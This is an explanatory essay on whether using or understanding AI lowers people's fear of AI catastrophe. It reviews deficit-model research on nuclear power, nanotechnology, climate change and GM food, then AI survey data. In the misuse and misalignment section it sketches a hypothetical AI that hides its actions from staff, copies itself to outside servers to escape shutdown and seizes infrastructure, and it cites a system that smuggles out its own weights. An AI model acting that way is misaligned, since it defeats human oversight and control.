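# How familiarity with AI affects people's judgements of catastrophic AI risk

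## The question and the terms it needs

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Experts disagree widely about how large that chance is, and so do members of the public. A common explanation for the public's fears is unfamiliarity with AI. On this view, people who use or understand AI see less reason to fear it. The evidence for this explanation seems mixed at first.

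Frequent users of AI tend to worry less than people who never use it. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude chatbot, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. Yet general concern about AI, meaning overall worry rather than belief in a catastrophe, has risen in the United States as use has spread. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then stayed about there. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbot use, meanwhile, grew from a third of adults in 2024 to about half in early 2026.

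Some invented numbers show why this is odd. Suppose that 50% of users worry and 70% of non-users do. If a fifth of the population uses AI, 66% of everybody worries. If half the population uses it, the figure should drop to 60%. So if using AI calms people, its spread should have lowered concern, and something else must have raised concern by at least as much. The other possibility is that using AI calms nobody and the people who took it up first were less worried to begin with. Researchers call this a selection effect, a difference between users and non-users that existed before they used AI and influenced who became a user. This is plausible here because when Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked non-users why they stay away from chatbots, the top reasons after lack of interest were worries about privacy and accuracy.

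### The deficit model

The idea that public worry about a technology comes from lack of knowledge, and shrinks as knowledge grows, is usually called the deficit model. It is much older than chatbots. Two predictions follow from it. At any given time, people who know more should worry less than people who know less, and a person who learns more should come to worry less than before. A single survey can test only the first prediction.

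Histories of the model often begin with *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report written for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, by a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer. The group thought that some grasp of how everyday technology works should make the world "a more interesting and less threatening place". They blamed the public's demand for absolute safety in medicines and nuclear power partly on ignorance of how risks compare. They also cited a 1982 American survey in which 90% of the fifth of respondents who were most interested in science and knew most about it thought the benefits of research had outweighed the harm, compared with 66% of the least attentive three-fifths.

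Bodmer's group was more careful than its reputation suggests, though. It did not expect wider understanding to produce agreement, and it asked for research into whether understanding affects people's attitudes at all. *Digging for the roots of the deficit model* (Nerlich, 2017) traces the name "deficit model" to a draft that a critic, the sociologist Brian Wynne, wrote for a workshop in May 1988, and finds no real endorsement of the model in the 1985 report. That reading seems a little generous, given the report's passages on threat and absolute safety.

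Wynne's best-known case against the model concerns sheep. In 1986 rain brought radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident down on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) recounts that scientists first told the farmers there would be no effects. Six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep, initially for three weeks and then indefinitely. The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, where roots can still take caesium up, so it kept returning to the grass and then to the lambs. The farmers also warned that one experiment would fail because it penned hill sheep in small plots, where they lose condition. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly dropped the experiment for that reason.

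In Wynne's interviews, these farmers' doubts about what experts told them came largely from their experience of the scientists and of the secrecy around a 1957 fire at the neighbouring nuclear site. Under the deficit model, those doubts would have come from ignorance. Wynne concluded that people judge information about a risk together with the institutions that supply it, and that trust in those institutions develops from social relationships. A person who learns more about an institution's record may well become more worried.

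Interviews in one farming region cannot show how often this happens, and some of Wynne's allies were wrong to turn against surveys. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007) accepted the criticism of what many experts assumed about the public, but objected that it had become an attack on survey research itself. Researchers can survey what people know without assuming that knowledge reassures them, and the results can show that it makes them more worried.

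### Four kinds of familiarity

"Familiarity" with AI can mean at least four different things, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

An office manager who has a chatbot draft letters all day has hands-on use, but may not know how the program learned to write. A retired teacher who never opens a chatbot but could answer most questions correctly in a quiz on how AI systems learn has tested knowledge. Self-reports don't measure this knowledge. Gottfried's team found that the share of Americans who say they have heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to about half in 2026. That is a finding about exposure, and it doesn't show how many of them would pass the quiz. An engineer who has spent ten years building software that reads X-rays has technical expertise. A philosophy student who cannot program but has read the arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe and the replies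 to them has acquaintance with risk arguments.

One might expect the engineer to have met those arguments too. Often that is not so. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew various concepts. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the claim that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and it is central to the case for worry. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with ideas of this sort. The most worried were slightly *less* familiar than others with practical machine learning. So in one and the same sample, technical knowledge and acquaintance with risk arguments went with worry in opposite directions. (Only one in ten of the people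 Field wrote to replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship. Worry may have led them to the arguments, and not the other way round.)

Opposite signs like these can do strange things to a survey that asks only about "familiarity". Take another set of invented figures, for the share of people in each group who worry about a catastrophe:

| | Has not met the arguments | Has met the arguments |
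|---|---|---|
| Does not use AI | 50% | 70% |
| Uses AI | 40% | 60% |

Within each column, the share of people who worry is 10 percentage points lower among users than non-users. Within each row, it is 20 points higher among people who have encountered the arguments. Now suppose that 80% of users have encountered the arguments but only 20% of non-users have. Then 56% of users worry overall, compared with 54% of non-users. A researcher who compared only these totals would report that users worry slightly more, even though they worry less than non-users with the same exposure to the arguments. If the arguments had reached both groups equally, the same comparison would show 10 points less worry among users.

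Real surveys contain milder versions of this. In Anthropic's data, worry about job loss falls with use of AI at work but rises with education. It is nearly 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among people with a high school education or less. The choice of outcome also matters. In *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026), respondents who were more familiar with AI rated automated decisions in healthcare as both riskier and fairer. Both associations were small, but they suggest that being positive about AI and being unafraid of it may not be the same attitude.

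### Misuse, misalignment and the cases between

Fear of an AI catastrophe also takes more than one form. Misuse risk is the risk that people will use AI to do harm. For example, an AI model could give a small group that wants to start a pandemic the expert guidance that its members lack and could not find on their own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

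Misalignment risk is the risk of harm from an AI system pursuing aims its makers and users did not intend. For example, a company might let an AI system run its computing centres and train it to keep a performance score high. Nobody involved wants to cause harm, but the system protects the score whatever the consequences. It hides what it is doing from the staff, copies itself to outside servers when they try to shut it down, and takes over other infrastructure until nobody can regain control.

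The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse, in which the user is the adversary, from misalignment, in which the AI is. Misalignment also requires that the AI in some sense knows it is acting against its developer's intent. If an AI agent overloads a power line because it was unaware of a maintenance problem, the paper classes this separately, as a mistake.

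Many scenarios involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah's team gives the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The safety report describes the reverse, in which misuse leads to the kind of takeover people associate with misalignment. In that scenario, a person deliberately instructs an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI should be free of it.

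Other cases involve no adversary. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates active loss of control, where a system works against human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people hand over important decisions because competitors are doing so or because they trust the system's judgement. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes the slow form of this, in which people gradually lose influence over society through drift and dependency, without any system seeking power. Strictly speaking, this is neither misuse nor misalignment, but a survey respondent who fears "losing control to AI" could easily have it in mind.

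The distinction between misalignment and misuse matters for familiarity because the same fact about AI can reduce fear of one and increase fear of the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods for making AI systems do what people want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since those systems will also do what people with terrible aims want. Somebody who finds after a year of daily use that a chatbot reliably follows instructions might reasonably become less afraid of a rogue AI and more afraid of a terrorist using a chatbot.

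### How surveys measure the judgement

Worry scales are the simplest instrument. Anthropic showed respondents 20 possible harms, had them flag the ones that concerned them, and asked how worried they were on a five-point scale. It counted everyone from "somewhat worried" upwards as worried, so its 64% for job loss includes many people who were only mildly uneasy. A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That may be true, but the poll didn't measure how big they think the risk is.

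Other questions make people choose between a few set answers. Pew's long-running item asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The middle option matters a good deal, since 37% chose it in June 2026 and only 9% chose excitement. In a Quinnipiac question that Roser sets beside it, on whether AI will do more good or more harm, 34% expected more good. Pew's item also measures the balance between excitement and concern, so a person whose excitement fades can move into the "more concerned" column without becoming more afraid. The question doesn't mention catastrophe, which is typical of the field. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI at the centre of most catastrophe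 scenarios, was almost absent from the empirical work.

Asking people for a probability measures their belief more directly. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of the question with the audience of a talk at Harvard, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%. Most of that difference probably comes from who chooses to attend such a talk, but the answer format also changed. The researchers could enter any number, while the audience picked from ranges, so 41% and 59% both counted as 50%.

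Finally, some surveys ask separately how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) did this for 18 scenarios, and US voters gave higher likelihoods than AI experts. A problem rated less likely is not always rated less serious. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Americans judged failures of critical AI systems less likely than most other problems listed, but about equally important. Rankings of concern can also differ from rankings of severity. Among the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth of 24 risks as a top concern, but 20th for severity. Part of this difference may come from the study's design, since experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose their concerns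 from the whole list.

A person can think extinction unlikely and still be very worried about it. A mother of two might put the chance of human extinction from AI in her children's lifetime at 1 in 100. Asked whether it will happen, she says probably not. Asked how concerned she is, she ticks "very". These answers are consistent, because a 1% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million, and she would not let her children board a plane with a 1 in 100 chance of crashing. Bodmer's group noticed in 1985 that a 1 in 100,000 chance of deformity from a whooping-cough vaccine caused considerable concern, and saw such cases as a reason to teach people about risk. But this mother already understands her number. If a year of using chatbots lowered it to 1 in 200, a survey that asked for probabilities would show that her estimate had halved, while a worry scale would probably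 show no change.

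## What knowledge did to opinion about earlier technologies

Researchers had tested the deficit model on other technologies for decades before chatbots arrived. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which respondents mark statements such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves" as true or false, and then give their opinion of science in general or of a particular technology.

### Surveys in forty countries

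*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 nationally representative surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Journals tend to favour striking results, so the team ran the same analysis on the raw data from every survey rather than relying on published results. Averaged across 499 estimates, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a science quiz were 0.08 standard deviations more favourable than others of the same age, sex and level of education.

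That is a small effect. Suppose 70% of one group worry about a technology, and a second group scores two standard deviations higher on the quiz, which is a very large difference. If worry follows a bell curve, a link of 0.08 would mean that about 64% of the second group worry.

The link varied by subject. It was 0.14 for attitudes to science in general and not significantly different for nuclear power. The nuclear result is the closest to AI catastrophe, since a typical question was how dangerous nuclear power stations are. People who knew more science were slightly less inclined to call them dangerous, as the deficit model predicts. The link was roughly zero for genetically modified (GM) food and slightly negative for environmental science.

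The subject of the quiz also mattered. Some surveys asked about biology and genetics, for example whether ordinary tomatoes contain genes or only modified ones do. When Allum's team used these scores instead of general science scores, the link with favourable views of GM food rose from about 0.03 to about 0.07. They took this as support for the idea that knowledge of the particular subject matters most. But using the biology scores made an even bigger difference for attitudes about environmental science, where they seem less relevant, and this fits the idea badly.

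Differences between countries accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. Martin Bauer and others had argued that the link fades in rich countries, where people take science for granted and feel freer to question it. Allum's team found that national income had no effect on the link, which was slightly stronger in countries where more young people go to university.

Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, later extended this work to 149,014 people in 144 countries. They estimated the link between knowledge and attitudes to science in general at 0.158, and it was positive everywhere except Morocco. Their measure of knowledge was crude. One of its three items asked whether respondents had ever heard of a vaccine, and another asked whether they had understood a definition of science that the interviewer had just read out. The attitude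 questions were about the benefits of science, so a person could answer all of them favourably and still be very afraid of a particular technology.

These surveys modestly support the deficit model's first prediction. They can't test its second, that people become less worried as they learn, because people who already like science may read more about it. Allum's team avoided causal claims for this reason.

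An average can also hide opposite effects. Allum's team cite a British study in which people with more textbook knowledge were more negative about research on human embryos, and another in which high knowledge was associated with both very positive and very negative attitudes to agricultural biotechnology. If knowledge strengthens the views of both supporters and opponents, the overall correlation between knowledge and attitudes can be close to zero. Sturgis's team mention a study of biofuels in which people who knew more about the underlying science saw more risk.

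### Nuclear power, dread and liking

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied what people mean when they call a technology risky. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked students, members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), members of the Active Club, and experts on risk to rate 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the others accordingly, so a rating of 200 meant 20 times as risky. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts judged it much less risky than the other groups did.

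The experts' ratings followed the number of deaths each activity caused per year so closely that the two seem to have meant the same thing to them. Laypeople's ratings followed it only moderately. Part of the difference was about facts, and here the deficit model has a point. Asked to imagine a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in the next year. (Prompt deaths exclude later cancers, so the two figures are not quite comparable.)

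The rest of the difference was harder to attribute to ignorance, because experts and laypeople mostly agreed on what nuclear power was like but disagreed on which of its features should count as risk. Slovic's team had everyone rate the 30 items on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether they have learned to live with it or feel dread. Experts and laypeople gave broadly similar ratings, and nuclear power was at or near the bad extreme on all nine. But laypeople's judgements of risk could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, how likely an accident was to kill, and their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' judgements of risk were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

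Many of the nine qualities were correlated, and two underlying dimensions were enough to represent them. Slovic's later work calls these dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk covers hazards that seem catastrophic, deadly and uncontrollable, while unknown risk covers hazards that seem new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. A hazard can be high on one and low on the other. For example, people dread handguns even though everybody knows how they kill, while hardly anyone dreads food colouring even though few people know what it might do to them over thirty years.

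This matters for the deficit model because familiarity should mainly reduce the sense that a risk is unknown. Dread, which better predicts how risky people think something is, could stay just as high. A family that has lived beside a reactor for twenty years may find it ordinary and still believe an accident would kill them.

The near-perfect prediction is of group averages, compared across 30 hazards. It helps explain why people in general fear nuclear power more than swimming, but not why one person fears nuclear power more than her neighbour does. Psychologists also dispute whether dread, as these studies measure it, is an emotion. It may largely reflect a belief that the consequences would be severe.

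Slovic and others later gave emotion a more direct role. The *affect heuristic* is the habit of judging a technology's risks and benefits by how one feels about it. People who do this will see more risk and less benefit in a technology they dislike, and the reverse in one they like. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes this inverse relationship as a consistent pattern across technologies from nuclear energy to carbon capture.

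A correlation like that could have other causes. To test this, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, had people read about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. Those who read that nuclear power had large benefits, for example, tended to rate its risks lower afterwards, although they had read nothing about its risks. Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and largely confirmed the pattern.

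According to the affect heuristic, people judge a technology's risks by how they feel about it. The deficit model may therefore be right that familiarity reduces fear, but wrong that knowledge is the cause. Good experiences with a technology should make people less afraid of it even if they learn nothing about its dangers, and a bad experience could make them more afraid without any new evidence of danger.

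### Nanotechnology, climate change and values

Nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, was a good test case in 2006 because most Americans knew almost nothing about it. In polls, the few who had heard of it were much more positive than everyone else. Some researchers concluded that support would grow as awareness spread, an idea that became known as the familiarity hypothesis.

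In *Fixing the Communications Failure* (2010), Yale law professor Dan Kahan defines *cultural cognition* as the influence of group values on beliefs about risk. His surveys place people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. Communitarians think society should look after its members' needs. Individualists have a motive to doubt that an industry is dangerous, because admitting the danger would give the government a reason to restrict it. Egalitarians who already blame industry for inequality have a motive to believe in the danger.

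*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested the two predictions on 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. About 350 others also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better medical treatments and cheaper energy, and a paragraph on its possible risks, such as harm from inhaled particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then judged whether the benefits would outweigh the risks, on a four-point scale where higher scores favoured the benefits.

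The information had no effect on average. The mean was 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it. But hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it, while egalitarian communitarians averaged 2.73 and 2.57. The journal version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), reports no support for the familiarity hypothesis.

Kahan's team also suggested that the polls reflected a selection effect. Among people who received no information, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. The familiar group were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership, pornography and gay marriage. Reading about nanotechnology is unlikely to have reduced their worry about mad cow disease, so something else about them probably made them both less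 worried in general and more curious about new technology. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan comments that people who are enthusiastic about technology and believe it can be safe tend to learn about new technologies first.

The selection effect seems convincing, but values can't fully explain why people familiar with nanotechnology judged it more favourably. In an earlier analysis of the same data, *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues held both value scales constant, along with sex, race, education, politics and views on other environmental risks. Familiarity was still by far the strongest predictor of a favourable judgement until they added a question about how nanotechnology made people feel, from "very bad" to "very good". Answers to that question predicted judgements better, which is not very surprising because it is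 so close to asking whether nanotechnology is good or bad.

The experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. The shifts were about 0.16 points on a four-point scale. Dividing 350 readers into four cultural types leaves fewer than 90 in each on average, and the team used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance in the predicted direction. Two paragraphs also convey very little knowledge. Because they were deliberately balanced, a defender of the deficit model could reply that they gave readers no particular reason to feel reassured.

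John Gastil, one of Kahan's co-authors, predicted on the Nanotechnology Project's website that attitudes to nanotechnology might divide as they had over nuclear power and climate change once it became more prominent. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, looked for such divisions in a large American survey with data from 2006 and 2010. They found that better-educated and more scientifically literate people were more divided by politics or religion over stem cells, evolution and climate change, but found little division of this kind over nanotechnology and GM food. However, nanotechnology never became very prominent, so Gastil's prediction has not really been tested.

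Under the deficit argument, knowledge should increase worry about climate change rather than reduce it, because most scientists think the public worries too little. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and tested them on basic science and mathematical word problems. Concern fell very slightly as scores rose, with correlations of -0.05 for science and -0.09 for mathematics.

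Values made a much bigger difference. Hierarchical individualists rated climate change 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 7.4. Higher combined test scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (-0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among the people with the best scores. The same was true of nuclear power. The small positive link that Allum's team found for nuclear power may therefore be an average across people whom knowledge affects in different ways.

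Kahan's team suggest that this is rational for the individual. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but it can lose him his friends. If a refinery worker in Oklahoma starts to talk anxiously about global warming, his colleagues may avoid him. People who are good at reasoning are also good at finding arguments for what their friends believe. The team offered this explanation provisionally and called for experiments to test it.

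Correlations of this size also mean that most of the four-point gap also existed among people with low scores, so knowledge added only a little to it.

Others have questioned what the tests measured, since a person can know that electrons are smaller than atoms and still know nothing about the climate. In *Knowledge as a driver of public perceptions about climate change reassessed*, Shi, Visschers and colleagues (2016) tested people in six countries on climate change itself. Those who knew more about its causes were more concerned, even after the researchers accounted for their values. Knowledge of the physical properties of greenhouse gases had no such effect. This fits the idea that knowing the relevant facts can change people's minds even when general science knowledge does not.

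Evidence that people with stronger reasoning skills are more biased is also mixed. In a later experiment, Kahan and others asked people to interpret a table of figures about gun control, and reported that those who were better with numbers were more biased towards their own political side. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) again found that people favoured their own side, but found no clear evidence that the bias grew with numerical skill. It seems well established that people's values affect how they judge risks, but much less certain that knowledge makes them more biased.

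### Genetically modified food

GM food is the best case for the deficit model because scientists broadly agree that the GM foods on sale are as safe to eat as other foods, while large parts of the public disagree.

In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked people in the United States, France and Germany how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then quizzed them on science and genetics. People who opposed GM food more strongly tended to score lower on the quiz but rate their own understanding higher. The team found a similar pattern for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

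The deficit model predicts the low quiz scores of strong opponents of GM food. Their confidence is more of a problem for the model, because people who think they already understand a subject have little reason to look for information about it. A survey that relied only on self-rated knowledge would have wrongly suggested that the strongest opponents were the best informed.

These results do not show whether teaching opponents more would change their minds. *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which American students learned about the science behind GM food over five weeks. By the end, they were more positive about GM food, more willing to eat it and less inclined to see it as risky. The paper's surveys also found that knowledge of this science predicted favourable attitudes better than general science knowledge did, much as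 Allum's team had found with their biology quiz.

This directly supports the deficit model's second prediction, and critics who call the model refuted should take it seriously. Differences in the teaching and the topic can explain why the result differs from that of the nanotechnology experiment. Five weeks of lessons is far more teaching than two paragraphs, and the lessons explained how the technology works, whereas Kahan's paragraphs listed possible benefits and risks. American opinion on GM food was also less divided by politics and religion, so students could change their minds without offending people they cared about. However, students in a course don't represent the public, and even a lasting change in their attitudes would be weak evidence of how teaching would affect the confident opponents in Fernbach's surveys, who might never take such a course.

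### What would have to hold for AI

The GM lessons worked on a subject where scientists agree that the danger is small. The deficit model contains two claims, that knowledge makes people calmer and that it moves them towards the experts' view. For GM food, both claims predict that knowledge will reduce concern. For climate change, the first predicts less concern and the second predicts more, and the results of Shi's team favour the second. The second claim predicts very little about AI catastrophe, because experts don't share a single view of it. The academic AI experts whom Brauner and colleagues surveyed saw less risk and more benefit than the public across 71 scenarios, but many AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at well over 10%.

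Learning undisputed facts might still calm people, but only if much of the public's fear rests on mistakes about AI, comparable to the belief that only modified tomatoes contain genes. Some of the fear may rest on such mistakes. Someone who thinks that today's chatbots secretly control the power grid would probably be relieved to learn more. But correcting a mistake can also make people more worried. Developers train a chatbot on huge amounts of data and often can't explain why it gives a particular answer. Many people assume instead that programmers write its rules line by line, and a student who learns otherwise has good reason to be less confident that developers can control what they build.

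Even if knowledge of AI reassures people, the effect may be small. A link as strong as the average that Allum's team found would produce a gap of about six percentage points between groups with very different levels of knowledge, as in the example above. That is much smaller than the 16-point gap in worry about job losses between daily users of AI at work and non-users. Using AI could have a stronger effect than knowing about it, but a selection effect like the one in the nanotechnology data could also produce the larger gap.

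Through the affect heuristic, use alone could lower fear of a catastrophe, but only if people carry their feelings about the chatbot on their phone over to the much more powerful systems in catastrophe scenarios. People might do this if they think of both simply as "AI", but would not if they think of them as separate things, as one might like X-rays and fear nuclear weapons. Slovic's two dimensions raise a similar doubt. Daily use makes chatbots less mysterious, but it gives people no experience of a system that could escape human control, and it does not make losing that control any less terrible to imagine.

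Cultural cognition would apply to AI only if the danger of AI became a matter of group loyalty, as climate change has in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco and a pastor in Alabama would each have to know what people like them are supposed to think about human extinction from AI, and face some social penalty for disagreeing. Where that is not yet the case, lessons about AI have a better chance of changing minds, as lessons about GM food did. But experts disagree about the danger of AI, so the teacher would first have to decide what to say about it.

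## Surveys comparing people who use or understand AI with people who do not

To test the deficit model's first prediction on AI, a survey needs enough people who use AI and enough who don't. Anthropic's Public Record survey is large enough to compare even small groups of users. Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel, in every American state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and race in each place, then weighted the sample to match the census. The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points.

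### Daily users and non-users

In Anthropic's data, people who use AI daily at work were 16 points less likely to worry about job loss than those who never use it there (54% against 70%). The gap was the same for the second most common fear, that people will become so reliant on AI that they can no longer think for themselves (46% against 62%).

The company suggests that hands-on use may teach people to work alongside AI, or may show them its limits. That is plausible for job loss, since a paralegal who has caught a chatbot inventing court cases may stop expecting it to replace her. It is less convincing for dependency, because daily users have the most opportunity to become dependent. The company also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a third of those who were not worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with a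 fifth of those who were worried. Job loss and dependency have little in common, so a gap of the same size for both looks more like a general difference in attitude than something users have learned about either.

About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and privately. These "integrated users", as Anthropic calls them, were less worried than the general public about all 20 listed harms, including AI "going rogue". Part of this difference could come from how people fill in questionnaires. Respondents began by flagging the harms that concerned them, so people who tend to tick few boxes would appear less worried about every harm.

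Yet 74% of integrated users wanted the government to be involved in AI, compared with 71% of everybody. With 2,717 integrated users in the sample, chance could produce most of that difference. Their preferences in eight specific areas, such as privacy and child safety, were also nearly the same as the public's. Heavy users may be relaxed about AI and still want it regulated. But integrated users were much less likely than the public to want AI development slowed or stopped. The question about government involvement covered developing AI as well as regulating it, so someone who wanted state funding for AI research but no new rules could say yes.

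Anthropic, an AI developer, paid for this research and has a commercial interest in finding that using AI reassures people. There is little sign that this distorted the results. YouGov did the fieldwork, and Anthropic warns that integrated users' calm probably reflects the outlook of people who adopt technology early. A bigger limitation is that Anthropic's written account gives percentages by AI use only for job loss and dependency. For the other harms, it gives the direction of the difference but not its size.

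### How a selection effect could produce the gap

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, half are enthusiastic about technology and half are wary of it. Among the enthusiasts, 20% worry about AI and 80% use it. Among the wary, 60% worry and 20% use it. Using AI has changed nobody's mind, so within each half, users and non-users are equally likely to worry.

| | Enthusiasts | Wary people | Share who worry |
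|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 400, of whom 80 worry | 100, of whom 60 worry | 140 of 500 (28%) |
| Non-users | 100, of whom 20 worry | 400, of whom 240 worry | 260 of 500 (52%) |

A pollster who compared users with non-users would find a gap of 24 points, 1.5 times the gap in the real data. The gap would disappear if she compared users with non-users separately among enthusiasts and among wary people, but she would need to know which group each person belonged to.

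Anthropic asked a question that comes close. Nearly two-thirds of integrated users said that they experiment with new technology before most people or adopt it early, compared with 30% of the general public, a difference of about 35 points. Daily users at work were 10 points less worried about job loss than the whole sample (54% against 64%). If the same was true of integrated users, early adopters would have to be about 29 points less worried than everybody else for this one trait to account for the whole difference (0.35 × 29 is about 10). That would be a large effect, about three times the gap in worry between the most and least educated people.

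So a taste for new technology probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. Integrated users were also more likely to be young, male, urban and employed, and any of these traits could add to the selection effect. Education works in the opposite direction. Integrated users are more likely to have been to college, and better-educated people worry more about job loss, so the gap might well be larger among people with the same education.

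Attitudes to AI also vary with personality. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study of Americans' attitudes, measured "affinity for technology interaction", or how readily people engage with technical systems. People who scored higher tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favourably, as did people who were more agreeable, less neurotic and less lonely. Using a chatbot might reduce loneliness, but it is unlikely to make people more agreeable. So at least some of the difference in attitude probably existed before people used AI, as with nanotechnology and mad cow disease.

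Statistical adjustment can only account for traits that researchers measured. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to use AI or not.

### What happens when wary people start using AI

A selection effect should weaken as a technology spreads. Suppose that use in the imaginary town grows until 90% of the enthusiasts and 60% of the wary people use AI, and nobody changes their mind. There are now 750 users, of whom 270 worry, and 250 non-users, of whom 130 worry. Worry among users has risen from 28% to 36%, but only because wary people now make up a larger share of users. Worry is still 52% among non-users and 40% in the whole town.

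Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults conducted from 5 July to 1 August 2026. It found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Half of all respondents described themselves as worried about AI. Among daily users, 48% did, which implies about 51% among everyone else.

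The Rutgers gap between daily users and the whole sample is 2 points, much smaller than Anthropic found. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI daily at work were 10 points less worried than the whole sample about job loss and 10 points less worried about dependency. But the surveys differ in too many ways to show that the gap shrank in the eight months between them. Anthropic asked about particular harms, while Rutgers asked about worry in general. Rutgers also counted anyone who used AI daily for any purpose, not just at work, and its online sample was not drawn at random, although it was weighted to match the population.

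Even so, nearly half of the people who use AI every day are worried about it, which suggests that familiarity alone would not reassure the public.

The figures that Gottfried and colleagues give for different groups of Americans in February 2026 are no easier to fit to the idea:

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect AI to affect society negatively |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 48% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 39% |
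| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 38% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 35% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% |
| Middle income | 49% | 42% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% |

Adults under 30 and people with high incomes are equally likely to use chatbots, but the young are much more pessimistic about AI. Age groups that use chatbots more are also more pessimistic, whereas between the top and bottom income groups, the one that uses them more is less pessimistic. Men and women are about equally likely to use chatbots at all (50% and 47%), but 43% of women expect a negative effect on society, compared with 36% of men.

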